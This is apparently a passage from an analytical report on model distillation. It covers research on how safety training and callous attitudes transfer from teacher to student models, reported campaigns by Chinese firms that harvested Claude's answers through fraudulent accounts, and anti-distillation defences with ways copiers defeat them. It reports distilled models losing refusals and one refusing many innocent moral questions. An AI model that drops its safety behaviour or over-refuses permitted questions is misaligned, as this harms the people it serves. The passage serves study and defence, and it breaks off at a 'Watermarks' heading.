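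Meaningful text can pass on a teacher model's attitude to harm, even to a student from another model family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept harm to people for the sake of a business goal, and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. None of this data involved a harmful request. Students from three model families trained on one set of answers or the other, then made decisions as a manager in situations that could hurt people. Granite, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the callous one. For a Qwen student, the figures were 59% and 31%.

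About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this influence. At these points the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training cut the difference by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. The effect was weaker and less regular with a Mistral teacher. The researchers also deliberately made their teachers differ, so the experiment doesn't show how much a normal commercial model would pass on. It does show that a teacher's answers can pass on more than a careful reader would find in them, even to a student built on a different base model.

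### Do distilled models lose their safety training?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding learn little or none of their teacher's safety training. This fits premise 2, since programming answers rarely contain refusals, but the Forum cites no experiment to support the warning.

Experiments partly support the warning. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using 15,000 harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that a Llama student complied with rose from 12% to 40% in one test, and a Gemma student's rose from 16% to 51% in another. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, without a teacher, raised the Gemma model's share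 to 53%. Any further training on harmless material may weaken refusals, so distillation isn't the only cause. Formatting also mattered, since without the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, the Gemma student's share rose only to 19%.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from reasoning models produced more stereotypes than ordinary chat models (10.5% against 4.9% on harmless prompts) and refused more innocent moral questions (32% against 0.5%). But they protected private information better, leaking it in 50% of cases in one test, compared with 97% for the chat models.

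Safety behaviour can pass from a teacher model to a student through deliberate distillation. *SafeSteer* (2026) distilled refusals from a teacher that had become so cautious it also refused nearly all harmless requests, but the student did not learn this excessive caution. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety still fell short of the teacher, and that using a larger or more capable teacher did not always close more of the gap.

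Unwanted behaviour can also transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up unsafe habits from an agent's records even after the records had been cleaned. Tang and Yen's students showed no consistent change in how often they refused harmful requests, although their attitude to harming people had shifted. Refusing a request and weighing a risk are evidently different behaviours, and one can transfer without the other. When the students later received safety training, fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour made them less careful about harm, while preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, made them more careful. Even then, the callous teacher's student remained less careful than a student of the unmodified teacher given the same training.

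The Forum's warning is therefore plausible for a company that collects only coding answers and adds no safety training. But it is wrong as a general law about distillation, because the outcome depends on the prompts, the student model's earlier training and what its owner does next.

### A version that survives

The evidence fits a boundary based on what the teacher's answers contain, rather than the one the original conclusion draws between pre-training and post-training. A student can learn from an affordable sample whatever those answers show often and reasonably completely, provided that its base model is good enough. The sample conveys little of the knowledge that seldom comes up or the behaviour that nobody prompts, and it doesn't include the practice tasks and graders used to train the teacher.

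This puts most post-training skills on the exposed side, because developers train them for customers to see in use. It puts most knowledge from pre-training on the protected side, because any one piece of it rarely appears. The familiar slogan is a fair rule of thumb, but it has exceptions in both directions. Common patterns of reasoning leak even if they come from pre-training, and a rival can easily miss refusals even though they come from post-training.

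## What copying is worth to a rival

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from Claude. It had counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, its newer counts for five Chinese companies came to about 190 million exchanges. Rivals clearly want the answers, but how much the answers improve a rival's model is much harder to establish, and nobody outside the accused companies has measured it.

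### The reported campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there go through proxy services that spread requests over thousands of accounts. The table combines the February counts with those in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the counts are minimums.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
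|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe wording |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Coding sessions, judging answers |
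| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cleaning and grading data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |

The periods differ a lot in length. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average about 860,000 a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Some reports, including *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP, give an earlier count of 28.8 million for Alibaba. That count covers April 22 to June 5, so it overlaps with the 151 million and shouldn't be added to it.

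OpenAI has published a much smaller count. According to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*), the company noticed a little suspicious activity on July 1, which grew until July 24 and 25, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern. There were 15,000 such users by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Just Security reports that OpenAI had already told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees were getting around its access restrictions to collect answers. Google counted over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning, but did not name a company.

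The US government has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, alleging that six named Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

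The reported targets are reasoning, coding and tool use, which are skills that a model displays in its answers. Nobody reports a campaign to recover weights or pre-training data through the interface. Some companies also used Claude for development work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had it help build infrastructure and practice environments for reinforcement learning, while Zhipu had it write training tasks, judge other models' outputs and filter data.

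### What a count of exchanges can show

Anthropic explains in some detail how it decided who was behind the requests. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's published plans. It has not released the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims. OpenAI's post contains no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot, and the company told Johnson's publication that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

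Identifying the company behind the requests, even with certainty, doesn't establish how it used the answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Exchanges that a company didn't save served its customers but didn't train its models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

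The counts also miss some copying. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations, but it cannot count those conversations as it counts requests from accounts it has identified.

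Volume is a poor guide to value. Muennighoff and colleagues taught a model to reason with only 1,000 traces, so OpenAI's 16,000 prompts could be valuable even though they are far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another US think tank, compares the February figures with the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. Interconnects estimates that the 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the research group Epoch AI estimates that R1's whole fine-tuning set contains 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that the exchanges would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even after being divided among the three companies.

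But the companies collected very different amounts. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, or 20 to 50 times R1's set. Moonshot collected 34 to 85 billion, or 5 to 13 times R1's set. DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion, less than it had used for R1. Interconnects reasonably called that amount negligible, but DeepSeek's July count is 80 times larger, so that judgment no longer holds.

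Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says that Anthropic's own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The threat report gives no figures for either claim, so we don't know how the Qwen models would have scored without Claude's reasoning.

### The models on the government's list

According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, before most of those twelve models existed.

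| Model on the list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not exact product names. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025. Whichever models the agencies meant, at least eight of the twelve on the list came out after R1.

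The agencies may have been using "V3" and "R1" loosely. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and it could have trained some of these on the newer American models. In that case the list is evidence about the updates, but the advisory itself describes R1 as released in early 2025. The list also doesn't fit the agencies' own dates, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. And it omits the most obvious candidate, OpenAI's o1, which was the leading commercial reasoning model when DeepSeek was training R1. Interconnects recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of stealing its reasoning traces.

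This suggests that the agencies assembled the list carelessly, or from intelligence about several later models. The list can't support precise claims about what went into the original R1, though DeepSeek may still have copied American models.

A second claim in the advisory is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. According to the September threat report, the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus models. The only attack on Fable it describes is Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, which Zhipu abandoned because Fable's safeguards got in the way. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but it hasn't published any.

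### Replies and counter-accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory within days. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over the allegations. Beijing had already accused American firms in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

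The charge of a double standard has some basis. During a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil one another's models, then said "Partly." Interconnects adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. It considers distillation standard practice, but thinks Chinese companies were wrong to fake identities and break through protections on hidden reasoning. The ministry's reply doesn't address the fake accounts.

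The accused companies have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September threat report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek said earlier that it added no synthetic data when pre-training V3's base model, but copied answers would matter most in post-training, which that statement does not cover.

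After Kratsios's accusation, several independent researchers also pointed out that nobody had produced evidence that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Claude, and some highlighted the model's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

### Looking for Claude in Kimi K3

Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can look for signs of Claude in it. Panfilov and colleagues had recovered some of Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning, and they used it to test Kimi K3 and several other open models. They ran Kimi on other companies' servers, a sensible precaution given Anthropic's allegation, because Moonshot's own service might have forwarded their requests to Claude.

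In the first test, the researchers gave Kimi the first 1% of Claude's reasoning on each of 30 difficult exam questions, usually a few words such as "This is a known" or "We consider". Kimi then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers measured how many words and short phrases its answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Claude's answer, picking the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts. For comparison, they did the same with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines.

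| Model | Questions | Overlap with Claude's answer, no opening words | Overlap after Claude's opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

A few of Claude's words made Kimi's answers much more like Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions, but hardly changed Inkling's answers. When the researchers gave Kimi the opening of Inkling's reasoning instead, its answers did not become significantly more like Inkling's, so Kimi doesn't just imitate whichever model's words it sees first. But without any added words, Kimi's answers were slightly less like Claude's than Inkling's were, so if Kimi learned Claude's style, it normally uses another one.

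The second test measured how likely each model was to write the next 16 tokens of Claude's text exactly. Given the first 1% of Claude's reasoning, Kimi would need about 400,000 attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage from Claude's answer, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 100 trillion. Given Claude's full reasoning, Kimi would need about 100,000 attempts and GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model, about 10 million. For passages from the hidden reasoning, Kimi would need around 10 billion attempts, so there is no sign that it memorised Claude's traces word for word.

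The third test is the least favourable to the idea of copying. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the models' reasoning apart by style, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Four opening words from Claude lowered Kimi K3's score against Claude from 0.99 to 0.97 and GLM-5.2's from 0.99 to 0.94, but the classifier could still separate them almost every time. Four words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered Kimi K3's score against Claude slightly further, to 0.96, so at least part of the drop has nothing to do with recognising Claude.

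Panfilov and colleagues call the findings "suggestive but inconclusive" and make no claim about the cause. Their sample was small, their copies of Claude's reasoning may contain errors, and they couldn't control how each hosting company ran the models. Kimi could also have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude conversations people have posted online. The results make it more likely that Claude's text went into Kimi K3's training, by whatever route, but they don't show how much it improved Kimi's abilities, because shared phrasing is a matter of style.

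### Core or supplement?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. That is weak evidence, since a company can do something on a large scale simply because it is cheap.

CNAS makes a more careful case. It argues mainly that competent companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put this much effort into copying if it didn't work, since that would be "a remarkable strategic error." CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and tests by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved models on particular benchmarks. It also notes that China has few companies selling expert-written training data and practice environments, which suggests that developers there get such material elsewhere.

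CNAS explains that nobody can measure the gain directly because that would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. Outsiders don't have the base model, the company's data or the copied answers, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skills are easier to copy, or because companies short of computing power work hardest on the skills they can sell.

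Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and trains open models, calls the benefits of distillation, or training on another model's answers, "very jagged". A company that has no training process for some skill can improve enormously by collecting a batch of answers from the leading model. Elsewhere the gain may be small or even negative, because the leading model's answers can interact badly with the rest of the training data, and working out how to use them takes research. Lambert thinks Anthropic is right to worry but does not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want the US government to sanction the companies involved, but they also call the size of the effect "unclear and disputed".

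The history of the gap between the two countries' best models gives little support to the advisory's view. SCSP tracks the gap using Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024. By that dating, the copying had been going on for only a few months when the gap was smallest, and the gap grew afterwards. Copying may have started earlier unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without it. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with real advances. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

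Lambert's description fits the evidence better than the agencies' does. Experiments with student models have shown the same unevenness. "Core" would mean that the companies could not build competitive models without answers from American models, which nobody has shown. But Lambert was responding to the February figures, and a company that collects 151 million exchanges in three months depends on them more than one that collects 150,000.

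### What a copier saves and what it still pays

DeepSeek has published costs for training V3 and R1, which makes it possible to work out what a copier would have saved. DeepSeek's figures assume that renting one Nvidia H800 processor costs $2 an hour.

| Step | DeepSeek's cost | A copier's position |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 | $5,328,000 | Pays this, or downloads a base model |
| Extending V3 to longer texts and post-training it | $248,000 | The same |
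| Training R1-Zero to reason without examples | $202,000 | Avoids this |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | $10,000 | Buys answers instead |
| Training R1 | $82,000 | Still pays this |

The total is $5.87 million. Suppose the copier buys as much text as R1's whole fine-tuning set, 6.4 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that costs

6,400 × $10 = $64,000

Copying replaces two steps that cost DeepSeek $212,000 and saves the copier $148,000, or about 2.5% of the total. If the copier also downloads a base model, it spends only $146,000 altogether, but it owes nearly all of that saving to the company that published the base model.

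DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it covers only the final training run and excludes all the earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said when it published the figure. The agencies complain that it is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of copied data. By the same calculation, even buying every token of R1's fine-tuning set at list price would have added only about 1%.

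That research is where copying can save serious money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments and for models that never came out. Epoch AI has not made such an estimate for DeepSeek, so the next step is only an illustration. Say that experiments cost four times as much as the final runs. DeepSeek's would then have come to

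4 × $5.87 million ≈ $23.5 million

If a copier can skip a quarter of those experiments because it has good answers to learn from, it saves about $5.9 million, or 40 times what it saves on the final runs. The quarter is a guess, and the dispute between Lambert and the agencies is in effect about how large that fraction is.

A company that can train on worked solutions doesn't have to discover how to get a model to produce them. It still has to find out which mixture of text to pre-train on, how to keep thousands of processors working together, and how to fit the copied answers into its own training. Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, which is far more than any copier could avoid spending.

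Costs have grown considerably since R1. At Interconnects' 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens and cost $15 million to $38 million at $10 per million tokens. The actual cost was probably lower, because much of the text in an agent's exchange is input, which providers sell for less than output, and the proxy services often use stolen cards and access keys. CNAS estimates that a leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars today and expects the cost to pass $1 billion by 2027.

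These prices weaken CNAS's main argument. If copying costs at most a tenth as much as a training run, it makes sense for a company to do it even for a modest improvement. The size of the campaigns shows that the companies expect the answers to be worth more than they cost, which is compatible with distillation being a useful supplement.

For a Chinese company, though, the benefit is greater than the price in dollars suggests. American export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy, so it may have money it can't spend on computing power. Each answer it buys from Claude is one it doesn't have to generate on its own chips. Interconnects describes buying answers as one of the few ways such companies can get more computing power, and a far easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. It is also less risky than building a data centre, because the buyer pays as it goes and can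 stop at any time.

Copying a model's answers also saves a rival time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A skill is worth most to a copier while only one company's model has it. Lambert expected Claude's advantage as an agent to become less distinctive within months of February 2026, as mathematical skill had, and expected copiers to then have many places to learn agent skills from.

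But a copier cannot avoid post-training, the largest item in a modern budget. Post-training made up about 5% of DeepSeek's published costs for V3 and R1, but SemiAnalysis projected that it would take up 55% of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026. Most of that computing goes to reinforcement learning, and a copier has to pay for its student model's attempts like any other developer.

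Copying also has drawbacks for the rival. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba had to move its requests to another. Companies that forwarded their customers' requests to Claude also exposed those customers' secrets to an American competitor, which is a good reason for customers who learn of it to leave. The secrets included working passwords for a Russian government database and internal plans of a Chinese technology company.

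Kevin Xu, an investor quoted in Interconnects, thinks companies that rely on distillation to stay near the front may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off could eventually make them stronger. Lambert thinks a student model can overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. However, Anthropic had the teacher's weights, its hidden reasoning and as many answers as it wanted.

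A developer that copies skills from a rival's model and then publishes its own weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, also shares those skills with its competitors. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill from an American model, the others can distil it freely from that developer's model. This makes copying more valuable to China's AI industry as a whole than to the company that paid for the American model's answers.

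## Technical and legal protection of the training investment

Customers can save every answer they receive, so keeping the weights, data and reasoning private doesn't stop anyone from training on the answers. A developer can try to make its answers poor training material, mark them so it can detect copying later, or rely on the law. Researchers have tested the technical methods almost entirely on small open models, and mostly on mathematics problems, so it is hard to say how well they would protect a leading commercial model.

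### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make the teacher model more likely to choose plausible tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

The developer doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It first measures the proxy's loss on a set of worked problems. It then works out which small change to the proxy's weights would raise that loss fastest, and saves two copies of the proxy. One copy has moved a small distance ε in that direction and is slightly worse at the problems. The other has moved the same distance the opposite way and is slightly better. For each candidate token v, the developer computes

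Δ(v) = [log p_worse(v) − log p_better(v)] ÷ 2ε

If Δ(v) is positive, training on v would make the proxy worse. To a first approximation, training on v raises the loss in proportion to how much v's log-probability rises when the weights move towards higher loss. With the two saved copies, the developer therefore doesn't need to run a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary.

The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

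exp(log p_teacher(v) ÷ τ + λ · Δ(v))

where τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would normally write "so" with a probability of 70% and "now" with 30%. If Δ is −1 for "so" and +1 for "now", a λ of 0.2 changes the probabilities to 61% and 39%. A token that started at 0.01% would stay at about 0.01% even with the same bonus as "now", so a mild defence seldom produces nonsense.

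λ is a trade-off weight and doesn't guarantee any level of quality. *The Distillation Game* derives a rule of the same form from a problem with an explicit limit. The teacher makes its text as useless as possible to the student, provided that the text's probability distribution stays within a set distance of the original. A tighter limit means a smaller λ. But the limit applies to the distribution, so the developer still has to check how many answers are right.

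Savani and colleagues used a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a mild setting lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. A stronger setting made the student less accurate than if it had never trained on the teacher's text, but cut the teacher's accuracy to 70%. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

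### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) leave the teacher model unchanged and edit its reasoning traces after it generates them. A second language model is instructed to rewrite each trace so that it is harder to learn from but keeps the same meaning and final answer. To find a good instruction, they had a language model propose candidates, trained small proxy students on the rewritten traces, and used the students' scores to guide the next round of proposals.

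They compared the result with anti-distillation sampling, using the same teacher as Savani and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Llama 1B student | Llama 3B student | Qwen 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 88.8 | 30.1 | 57.7 | 74.9 |
| GSM8K | Anti-distillation sampling | 63.6 | 7.9 | 19.6 | 30.5 |
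| GSM8K | Trace rewriting | 91.7 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| MATH | None | 64.8 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 44.2 |
| MATH | Anti-distillation sampling | 59.4 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| MATH | Trace rewriting | 87.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 13.7 |

Rewriting hurt every student more than sampling did. It also raised the teacher's scores, because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was a much larger model that corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company selling the strongest model available is unlikely to have a better one to make corrections, and it would also have to pay for a second model to rewrite every trace. *The Distillation Game* also found that rewriting can substantially reduce the quality of the reasoning a customer reads, which accuracy scores don't measure.

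### Corrupting the style

Another method needs less computation and changes the teacher's style only for customers the company suspects of copying. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) had a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters answer 200 questions normally and then in each of four awkward styles. The answers start with an irrelevant problem in the first style, follow a wrong method before correcting it in the second, use dense jargon in the third, and read like informal thinking aloud in the fourth. Each style's steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal activations when it answers in that style and when it answers normally. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes produces the style without a special prompt. The software switches among the four styles unpredictably so that a copier can't learn to filter out just one.

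Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that the teacher's accuracy hardly changed. On GSM8K, three of the students lost roughly 9% to 11% in accuracy. On MATH-500, two of them lost 10% to 12% and the third, a Llama model, lost 5.7%. A stronger student, Qwen3-8B, lost only 6% to 7%. These losses are much smaller than those from trace rewriting, but the method takes far less compute. Answering 20 questions took 236 seconds, compared with 200 without a defence and 719 with anti-distillation sampling.

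Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested how easily a copier could clean up the text. An older paraphrasing program didn't help, but a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did. They told it to keep every fact and calculation, remove anything irrelevant and write plainly. Models could then learn easily from the text again. For three of the four styles, the extra detail in the corrupted text seemed to make the cleaned-up version better training material. Anyone with the resources to train a serious competitor can run a 14-billion-parameter model.

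The method also depends on the company identifying copiers correctly. When the researchers corrupted only half of the training answers, the students did about as well as with no defence, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. A copier who spreads requests over thousands of accounts needs only some of them to escape notice. The researchers did not measure the harm to honest customers flagged by mistake, who could not tell that their answers were deliberately awkward. Strong steering can also introduce errors. In one test, the model calculated the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, but rounded too early and answered $9.96 instead of $10.

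### Students that adapt

Spoiled text is often easy to recognise, but most tests of these defences assume that the copier trains on every answer it receives. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied anti-distillation sampling to their Gemma teacher at a cautious setting, 10% of its answers contained repetition loops and 19% lacked a final answer. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that a copier can filter out such answers, request replacements or use a small language model to flag the spoiled ones.

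One proposed defence is to delete a few influential sentences from each reasoning trace, starting with those that plan the next step, express doubt or check earlier work. The calculations and the final answer stay, so the trace still reads naturally. In the reported tests, this consistently made student models trained on the traces worse. However, customers would want the deleted sentences when checking whether the model had noticed a mistake. Student models may not always need them, since Zhang and colleagues' students learned just as well from more direct, reconstructed traces.

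*The Distillation Game* tested a student that makes better use of the spoiled text. For each trace, the student estimates how much training on it would reduce its loss on a separate set of problems. It then trains mainly on the most helpful traces, giving each a weight proportional to

e^(η · value)

where η controls how selective it is. A trace that solves the problem gets a high weight, while one that breaks down into the same word over and over gets almost none. This student doesn't send any extra requests or rewrite anything.

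The paper also introduces a defence that needs less computation, which draws each token from a blend of the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities. This suppresses text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time taken to generate answers.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
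|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1× |
| GSM8K | Anti-distillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Blend with proxy | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1× |
| MATH | Anti-distillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Blend with proxy | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, anti-distillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5. The teacher also lost 5 points, so the defence hurt customers about as much as the copier, and the company's computing time nearly tripled. The defence worked better on MATH, where the teacher lost less than one point and the adaptive student lost about two.

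Besides reweighting the traces, a real copier could clean them up with another model, discard them and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers, or continue with reinforcement learning, which undid much of the damage in earlier experiments. Ma and colleagues tested trace rewriting against a simple paraphraser and a training method that emphasises the most informative steps, and both made the student models even worse. But the simple paraphraser also failed against corrupted style, where a capable language model succeeded, so this is weak evidence that trace rewriting would work against a real copier.

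### Good answers are good training material

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of simpler defences against the least sophisticated copier possible, one that sends each of 10,000 prompts once and trains on the unedited replies. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was one with 7 billion. The table shows the case with no defence and four of the nine settings. HumanEval+ is a programming test, and the last column is the accuracy a customer would get from the altered answers, calculated from Jiang's percentage losses.

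| Change to the teacher's answers | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Customer's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

The first three defences hurt the customer more than the student model. Paraphrasing was even worse for code, lowering the share of the teacher's programs that passed their tests from 98.8% to 87.2%, while the student lost just over one point.

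Removing the teacher's working was the only change that greatly harmed a student, and only in mathematics. This result needs some caution, because the program that removed the working probably often deleted the final answer too. Removing the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its answer, yet the accuracy of the answers the customer received fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. If the program did delete answers, the student was learning from broken examples.

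The other results may understate how well the defences work. Zhang and colleagues measured a 7B Qwen model at 71.2% on MATH-500 before any distillation. Jiang's undefended student scored 67.8%, so it may have gained nothing in mathematics from its teacher, which would leave a defence no gain to remove.

Jiang's explanation for the pattern is still persuasive. Customers pay for answers that are correct and informative, and a student model learns from those same qualities. Paraphrasing preserves them, so a paraphrased answer is still useful for training. A defence has to target something in the text that the student needs and the customer doesn't. Reasoning is the best candidate when a customer wants only the result, but in programming the result is the code, which contains most of the reasoning a student needs. Ma and colleagues achieved larger losses, but they did so by spoiling an explanation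 that some customers want to read.

### Watermarks

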